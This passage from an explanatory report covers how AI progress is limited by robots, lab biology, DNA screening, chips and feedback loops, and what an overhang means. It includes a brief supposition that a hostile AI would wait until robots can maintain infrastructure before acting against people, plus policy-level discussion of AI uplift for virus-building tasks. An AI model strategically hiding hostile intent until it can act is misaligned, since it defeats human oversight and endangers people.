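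The tasks left to people may not slow growth for a while. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. On his timetable, that would take about a decade. Lee objects that the remaining work is scattered. Even if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there, and he doubts that a few thousand people could cover all such places. Both can be right, because the remaining work might hardly limit growth and still require millions of people.

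### How long human hands will be needed

Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without human labour within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. An AI hostile to people would have reason to wait until then before acting against them, since it would still need people to keep its electricity running.

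Both forecasts count from today, not from the arrival of AI that can do most office work. Lee gives some idea of that gap: he expects 10 to 20 years between a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and at least 100 million affordable, repairable copies. Production figures suggest a somewhat shorter wait. Manufacturers will ship perhaps 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and reaching 10 million a year would take seven or eight doublings. That would take about four years at the recent pace, with shipments almost quadrupling in a year. It would take six to ten years at the doubling times of 10 to 16 months that an Epoch AI study cited by Binder found for mature kinds of robot.

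A reasonable guess is that robots will take over most physical production five to ten years after AI can do most cognitive work, and that an economy with no need for human manual labor will take ten to twenty. The lower figures require factories and power stations to be built much faster than they are today. All of these estimates depend on Cotra and Binder's view that today's robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. If a durable hand with a sense of touch requires new science, even twenty years could be too short. If AI that can do most cognitive work doesn't arrive until the mid-2030s, millions of robots may already be in use, which would shorten the delay.

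## Biotechnology and laboratory work

Laboratory biology requires handling that is hard for robots. A technician has to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep cells free of contamination for weeks and notice when a dish looks wrong. AI can plan an experiment in minutes, but somebody has to carry it out, and the cells grow no faster than before.

### From a design to a product

Suppose a company wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. Its scientists read about similar enzymes and use design software to propose new ones. They send the DNA sequence for each one to a supplier, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it to them. Technicians put the DNA into bacteria, the bacteria produce the enzyme, and the technicians test it on stained cloth. Most of the new enzymes fail, so the team repeats these steps. Once an enzyme works, the company has to produce it by the tonne, which takes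 different equipment. A new medicine goes through the same steps, plus tests in animals and in people.

| Step | What AI can do | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Find, read and summarise papers | Checking the answers |
| Design | Propose proteins, experiments and very small genomes | Finding out which proposals work |
| Obtaining DNA | Write the sequence to order | Manufacture, delivery and safety checks |
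| Hands-on work | Give instructions and direct some robots | Learning to handle materials, growing cells |
| Testing | Analyse results | Waiting for cells, animals or patients to respond |
| Production | Help with planning | Building plants and getting approval |

Scientists use AI mostly for desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. More ambitious systems also propose what to study. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two of them, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which did in hours the reading and analysis that usually takes a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness,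 but the treatment still has to go through all the slow steps of development.

### Whether AI can make up for missing skill

Making a dangerous organism involves many of the same steps as legitimate laboratory work, so attackers' lack of hands-on skill may protect the public. How much it does so is disputed, because AI has become very good at answering questions about laboratory work. In 2025 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

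Novices can use some of this knowledge, at least on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as those without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit Active Site, tested whether the advantage carries over to a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, whereas earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first took a four-hour course on using AI.

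The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three are the core steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

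| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to tell much. The data are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The organisers had planned for far more successes, and the forecasters they consulted had also expected far more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecast was that 27% of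 the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish.

Partial progress is more informative than completion, since few people finished. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of those stages, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the stage. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rate, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large one seems unlikely.

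### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

In a written test, the model answers a clear question from an expert, but novices in the trial had to work out what to ask and often lacked the knowledge to notice a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

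Some of the AI advice was also bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA-assembly task. Before starting the practical part, each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which AI could in principle do by itself. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because they had requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them finished the task.

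Of the people who started with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. The true figure would probably be lower, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful. But the reanalysis undermines a popular interpretation of the trial, that only practice could have helped these novices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they think future trials could find a larger benefit.

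A trial can also miss a real benefit when few participants succeed. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of choosing the right method from 30% to 90%, while the chance of carrying it out stays at 10%. The novice's score on a written test triples. Success in the laboratory also triples, but only from 3% to 9%. In groups of this size, that is about two people versus seven, a difference that could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard.

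It's also unclear whether such trials overstate or understate what would happen elsewhere, as GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges. Active Site made its participants' work easier by giving them a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and by not requiring them to combine the tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and the AI models they used are now well over a year old. The trial also included no trained biologists, whom AI might help more because they can ask better questions and recognise bad advice. The trial is decent evidence that AI in 2025 didn't make most beginners competent in a laboratory, but weak evidence about what AI can do for beginners or experts at the end of 2026.

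### AI-designed genomes and automated laboratories

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a bacteriophage that can't infect people (Igiogbe 2026, *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*). The AI model, Evo 2, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. It generated whole new genomes when prompted with a fairly long stretch of DNA. The researchers built the most promising genomes and put them into bacteria, which produced new viruses.

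These bacteriophage genomes were the first working genomes of their kind from an AI system, but they had only 11 genes each, compared with about 20,000 in a human. Biologists had also studied the original virus for some ninety years, and a bacteriophage is easy to test because it either multiplies in bacteria or doesn't. The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI can design larger genomes, or anything that takes months to test. Igiogbe also points out that designing something that works is different from understanding why it works.

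Automated laboratories use robots for some of the hands-on steps in experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, testing more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The experiments cut production costs by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The task suited the equipment because each test was small and its result was easy to measure.

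Most biology is harder to automate. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that robots can so far automate "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many research groups.

A laboratory that runs itself needs AI that can decide what to try next, and AI is still weak at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turns the records of real drug and genomics research into 20 tasks. In each task, an AI agent reads everything the laboratory knew at some point and chooses the next step. Graders then compare that choice with the laboratory's own decision on 20 to 22 criteria. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence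 hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it. The test is small, and an agent would lose marks for proposing a better experiment than the laboratory's. Even so, scores this low suggest that scientists will keep choosing most experiments for a while.

### More ideas than experiments

If AI speeds up everything except experiments, untested ideas should pile up, and there are signs that this is happening. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and fewer said it had shrunk. About 44% said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as doing experiments and collecting data.

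The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it relied on their own estimates. Hall also quotes Codreanu's figure that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. A scientist in that group who saves seven hours would spend more than an hour and three-quarters of it on checking.

A growing backlog of untested ideas can be useful, because a scientist who can run two experiments will probably do better choosing them from twenty ideas than from three. But the gain depends on choosing well, and having more ideas doesn't increase the number of experiments the scientist can run.

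AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in biomedicine. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attributes much of the difference to the difficulty of checking results. A computer can check many mathematical results almost instantly, so an AI system can generate a huge number of attempts and keep the few that work. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and often leave room for doubt. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Checking a thousand attempts would take about 17 minutes at one second each, but about 83 years at one month each, unless a laboratory could run many experiments in parallel.

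Clinical trials are slower still. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether they get better, and some side effects take years to appear. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test in people. If AI cut the design time to nothing, patients would get the drug after seven years instead of ten. Designing many more candidate drugs wouldn't shorten the testing, and might lengthen it if the trials had to compete for patients and staff.

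AI could do more by picking better drugs to test. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, raising that to one in five would double the number of new medicines without making any trial shorter. But the best data on what works in people come from the same slow trials.

Some of the delay comes from rules and organisation rather than biology. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how AI helps with early drug research, but attributes many of the remaining obstacles to policy and operations. Better organisation or different rules could remove some of these obstacles, but a side effect that takes five years to appear would still take five years to observe. Safeguards on AI also restrict research. Anthropic was blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model at the time, though it planned to give scientists access later.

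### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Most laboratories buy their DNA, which gives suppliers a chance to check what they are making and for whom. Screening software compares each order with a list of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and looks for a legitimate reason for the order. When the software flags an order, the supplier investigates and may refuse it or report it to the authorities.

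Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus and private companies started work on safeguards. Screening costs money, so suppliers that do it have to compete with others that don't.

The American government tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research has to buy it from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Certified suppliers have to use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified,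 check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It doesn't cover companies, individuals or laboratories that use only private money, and a later president could revise it. So at the end of 2026, no American law requires every supplier to screen. Two bills before Congress would come closer to requiring this, and large American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in an *Open Letter* (2026), which GEN reported.

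Screening outside the United States is uneven. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also discusses efforts in New Zealand and argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That would leave out suppliers with few American customers. The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting that goal could still leave nearly one supplier in five doing less.

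### Desktop machines and unfamiliar sequences

Desktop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA in-house instead of ordering it. Earlier guidance from ASPR, the preparedness office of the American health department, recommended that manufacturers build in screening and check their customers. The November policy goes further by requiring that the machines it covers not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

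Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, warns that the policy covers only new machines. The weak point is therefore the machines that laboratories already own, which the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or accept as trade-ins. The policy also gives NIST a lot of work in a short time without guaranteeing funding. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

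AI-designed proteins are harder for screening software to detect because a list of known dangers is less useful for recognising new ones. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, SynthID Bio, an early Google DeepMind system that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier could use a watermark to recognise that a sequence came from a particular design tool, but only if the tool's developer had added one.

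Automated laboratories could also weaken screening. If a laboratory makes its own DNA and runs experiments for customers over the internet, no outside supplier sees the order, and the customer needs much less hands-on skill. The Active Site trial suggests that a lack of such skill still stops many beginners, so reducing the need for it could matter more than improving written advice. But the operator of an automated laboratory can see what each customer wants to make and do. If it screens sequences and customers as carefully as a good DNA supplier does, it could catch a dangerous request before any experiment begins.

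## Feedback loops between AI and the inputs it uses

AI can help produce the scarce inputs it depends on. It already writes much of the code that labs use to build its successors, and in time it might design better chips, run the factories that make them and earn the money to pay for both. This is a feedback loop, in which better AI leads to more or better inputs, which lead to better AI. A shortage of chips or electricity may therefore be temporary if AI can add to the supply.

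### Better software, better chips and more factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the ways people use a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each new chip performs more computation. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running the factories and mining the raw materials.

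| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

The software loop is the quickest because a lab needs only to train a new model to benefit from a better algorithm. Improvements added after the main training run take even less time. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but the design doesn't speed up chips that are already in data centres. Suppose the industry makes as many chips in a year as already exist, and a new design is twice as powerful. After a year, total computing power will have tripled, whereas with the old design it would have doubled,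 so the new design will have raised the total by only 50%.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over the loops in the same order. Software labs can record their own work and use it as training data, but much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice at companies outside the AI industry. Testing a chip idea also often takes a physical experiment. Chip production needs advanced robots as well.

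The chip and factory loops are slower than the software loop but more likely to accelerate once they are running. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For software, the paper cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could accelerate or slow down. For chips, each doubling of all research inputs has historically brought about five doublings of computation per dollar, although those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. For factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots raises output further.

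The percentages are rough judgments, and they leave out regulation and war. The 50% for software looks high if Whitfill and Wu are right that researchers need large experiments. But the ranking is plausible, and it is consistent with the paper's "bumpy" scenario, in which progress stops and starts. In that scenario, AI-driven software research raises effective compute about a thousandfold, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then slows. Progress picks up again only after AI has improved chips and factories. In a faster scenario, software gains at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking before software research slows.

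### The financial loop

AI also generates revenue, which pays for chips, electricity and data. This financial loop already operates within companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that leading labs' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and that Anthropic's has grown faster.

AI labs' revenue doesn't yet cover their spending, however. Outside investors pay for most of it, so the loop depends heavily on what they expect AI to earn later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is in a stronger position because it makes large profits from advertising. It plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

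The financial loop could also run through the whole economy, with AI raising national income and some of the extra income paying for more AI. There is little sign of that so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

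A lab with more cash can outbid its rivals for memory chips, but if every lab has more cash, the price of memory rises and the number of chips stays about the same until manufacturers finish new factories. The financial loop therefore has the same multi-year delay as the chip-production loop, unless the money goes to something that suppliers can expand quickly.

### When progress speeds itself up

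AI can help with its own development for years without progress getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues show why machines able to design better machines would not necessarily bring an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stay fixed.

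The elasticities in their model are simpler than the elasticity of substitution. Each is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3.

The simplest version of the model has only human researchers. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms and *d* be the elasticity of the pace of discovery to *A*. If *d* is 0.4, researchers add improvements 0.4% faster when algorithms get 1% better. But the algorithms they are improving are also 1% better, so the percentage growth rate falls. In most industries *d* is well below one, so steady growth takes ever more researchers.

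The next version adds AI that helps with the research. Let *c* be the elasticity of AI's capability to algorithmic efficiency, and *r* the elasticity of the pace of discovery to capability. If *c* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5, algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.9% more capable, which speeds up discovery by half that, or 0.45%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it because each step scales the effect of the one before.

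Progress accelerates if all the loops together exceed one:

*d* + *r* × *c* > 1

With the numbers above, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, so growth slows. If AI were more useful in research and *r* were 0.8, the total would be 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, and growth would speed up.

The difference is small at first. Suppose algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months to double. The next doubling takes about 13 months at 0.85 and about 11 at 1.12. The eleventh takes 34 months in the first case and five in the second. If the elasticities never changed, doublings in the second case would shorten so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about twelve and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical result, which real limits would prevent.

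The elasticities probably won't stay constant. If AI researchers are waiting for chips to run experiments, making the researchers smarter speeds up discovery less, so *r* falls. Cunningham and colleagues also expect weak links to cause "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls until there is progress on the rest.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep improving at optimising algorithms, where a computer can measure success, without getting much better at running a hospital or judging which research questions matter. The condition could then hold for AI research with little effect on the economy.

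Adding the financial loop makes the condition longer but doesn't change its logic. The first example fell short of one because 0.4 + 0.45 is less than 1. An equivalent test divides 0.45 by 1 − 0.4, which gives 0.75, still below one. In this form, the loops that run through money simply add to the total:

*rc*/(1−*d*) + *mt* + *mcx*/(1−*d*) > 1

Here *m* is the elasticity of a lab's budget to AI capability, *t* is the combined elasticity of capability to training compute and data, and *x* is the elasticity of discovery to the compute used in research. If *m* is 0.2, *t* is 1 and *x* is 0.3, the total is 0.75 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 1.04. A software loop that would have died out with a fixed number of chips accelerates if its earnings are used to buy more. The formula assumes that compute and data grow in proportion to spending, which is too optimistic while chip factories are at full capacity.

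### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues then try to estimate the three quantities they need for the condition without the financial loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

One is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and they assume that research effort has grown at the same rate, based on growth in staff and chips. Each doubling of effort has therefore produced about one doubling of efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns may be strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the one-to-one ratio comes from years in which labs added people and chips, so it may not hold for a vast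 number of AI researchers working in parallel.

Another is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They estimate, from data on the effect of more training compute, that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 6.5 points.

There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, how much each point on the index raises research productivity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. An increase of 6.5 points would also have to raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% a point.

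Each point of recent progress seems to have raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase.

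The 9% is probably too high. It is based on the engineers' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely to be exaggerated, and the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one input to research, so making them four times as productive raises total research effort by less than fourfold.

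But the threshold is just as uncertain. The calculation uses the older estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year. With Ho's 2026 best guess of tenfold and nothing else changed, the required gain falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. With the 2.5-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach and colleagues for training at the largest scale, it rises to about 18%. Both estimates are credible, so even if the 9% is correct, it is unclear whether it is enough.

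An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions that AI and human researchers made during AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. At most, the calibration supports the conclusion that AI research probably hadn't reached a self-sustaining acceleration by mid-2026 and that the feedback loop was getting stronger.

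### Earlier and later models of the same loops

Economists and AI researchers built models of these loops before AI could contribute much to research. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023) assumed that the share of human work AI can do depends on effective compute. As AI does more work, it speeds up research on software and chips and raises economic output, all of which increase effective compute. Davidson's median estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. The model showed that a gradual transition could still be very fast. Its dates depended on a guess about how much compute full automation would need, and the plausible values covered many orders of magnitude.

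GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, models the financial loop better than Davidson's model, which largely assumed how fast spending on AI would grow. In GATE, society chooses how much to consume now and how much to invest in chips, algorithms and other capital, and it pays extra for expanding too quickly. However, GATE assumes that whoever makes these choices can foresee the returns. It may therefore predict investment earlier than it would happen, because real investors disagree about what AI will earn and sometimes panic.

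In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues treat research as a network in which progress in one field helps others. Two fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. This happens when the product of the links between them exceeds the product of the amounts by which their internal feedback loops fall short of one. Suppose the loops within software research add up to 0.8 and those within chip research to 0.7, leaving shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose also that 1% better software speeds up chip research by 0.3%, and 1% better chips speed up software research by the same amount. The product of the links, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, is greater than the product of the shortfalls, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so both fields accelerate.

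In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. That is far faster than the roughly four decades in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. Both models allow for bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but the two sides disagree about how fast AI can do that. The six-year figure is best read as a measure of how strong the links between fields could be, rather than as a forecast, because no field has yet handed all of its research to AI.

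### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the work. AI wrote more than 75% of production code by then, according to The News International. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

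Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different account. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

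Both accounts can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress takes more research effort every year. AI could be a major factor in that progress by supplying much of the extra effort, even if the rate of progress stays the same. Writing code is also only part of research, so automating it speeds up a whole project much less than it speeds up the coding.

Kavukcuoglu also cited the pace of releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, all variants of one generation that balanced speed and depth differently. This pace shows that a company can turn its research into products quickly, but it is weak evidence that the research itself is accelerating. The October report deserves more weight because it assessed the whole research process, although it came before most of these releases and outsiders cannot easily check a company's measurements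 of its own work.

If the loop strengthens, the first sign should be a rise in capability per unit of chips and staff. The amount of code AI writes is a poor indicator because it is already close to its maximum and provides little information about the remaining work.

### How a brake becomes an accelerator

A scarce complement slows AI down as long as its supply is fixed. When the supply starts to grow, the complement can speed AI up instead, for two reasons.

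One reason capability can jump when a shortage of one input ends is that the other inputs have kept improving in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and compute. Suppose both start at 10, so capability is 100. Researchers then double algorithmic efficiency to 20, but capability stays at 100 because there aren't enough chips to use the better algorithms. When compute also reaches 20, the better algorithms take effect and capability jumps to 400, compared with 200 if algorithmic efficiency had stayed at 10.

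AI can also start to produce the complementary inputs that are scarce. At present, a lab that runs out of chips has to wait for people to build factories. Meanwhile, its AI systems might work on chip design, since a shortage makes better chips more profitable, and later on planning and building the factories. Each of these steps makes a fixed input part of a feedback loop. The same happens in physical production if robots can build robots.

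The delay before this happens could be long. Someone has to pay for the factories before AI can run them, and builders need time even if AI does all the planning. A lab's software progress might therefore slow for several years and then speed up again, as in the bumpy scenario of Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. Anyone who measured the elasticities during the slow years would conclude that the feedback was too weak to matter.

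Some complements can't be part of such a feedback loop because AI can't produce them. Examples are patients for a clinical trial and planning permission in an Ohio town whose voters have banned large data centres.

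## Whether a delay caused by a missing input makes AI safer

A shortage of chips, power or robots postpones AI's dangers along with its benefits, and people can use the extra time to study the technology and prepare for it. But the other inputs may keep growing in the meantime, so that progress jumps when the shortage ends. Researchers call this buildup an overhang.

### How an overhang forms

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as chip sales have grown recently, but its power stations open two years late. When they open, the country has 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as many chips as when the delay began, and it can switch them all on at once.

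It would have had the same number of chips by then without the shortage, so in this example the delay never makes AI more powerful on any date. But people lose the stage in between, when they would have been running 2.5 times as many chips and might have found and fixed smaller problems. If AI also helps to make its own inputs, the delay does more good, because AI contributes less to the supply during those two years.

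An overhang doesn't always form. Idle chips cost money and newer ones soon outperform them, so a company that doesn't expect to get power stops ordering chips, and chipmakers then postpone new factories. If the stock of chips grew only 1.2-fold a year as a result, it would be 1.44 times its starting size after two years. The largest overhangs should come from shortages that buyers expect to end soon, such as when a utility keeps postponing a grid connection.

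Unlike chips, ideas are almost free to store, so researchers who can't yet use a better training method can write it down and use it later. But a lab short of chips may miss methods that help only at large scale.

### Bostrom on faster hardware

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether faster progress in computer hardware would be good. He worried that hardware would be plentiful by the time somebody found the right software, a situation known as a hardware overhang. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his argument, more hardware brings AI sooner and lets developers rely on brute force, so they need less understanding of what they build. It also makes the overhang larger and the jump in AI capability faster, which leaves people less time to respond and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach. More hardware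 also lets small projects, which Bostrom expected to be less careful, compete with large ones.

He thought one advantage of a fast jump was that a single project would be more likely to end up in control, with no contest between rivals. He still thought faster hardware was bad on balance if future generations count. Someone who cares only about people alive today has a stronger reason to want faster progress, since advanced technology might save some of them from dying.

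The summary also reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei. One starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, which suggests that something usually stops them before they spread through space. A hostile AI would probably spread through space too, so the danger may be something else that comes before AI, which would make waiting riskier than Bostrom assumed. The argument is very speculative, and an AI could also destroy a civilisation without spreading through space.

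The other objection is better. Bostrom thought existing hardware was probably good enough for most of the ways computers help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. Safety researchers now have capable models to study, partly because of hardware built since 2014.

Bostrom was right about brute force, because labs built today's models largely by training bigger networks on more data, and nobody fully understands how they work. His picture of idle hardware fits 2026 less well, since labs use nearly every chip they can buy and small projects can't afford a gigawatt site. The closest thing to a hardware overhang is the large share of chips that labs use to serve customers and could move to research.

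### Pausing a training run

A company can also create a shortage on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. He says no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

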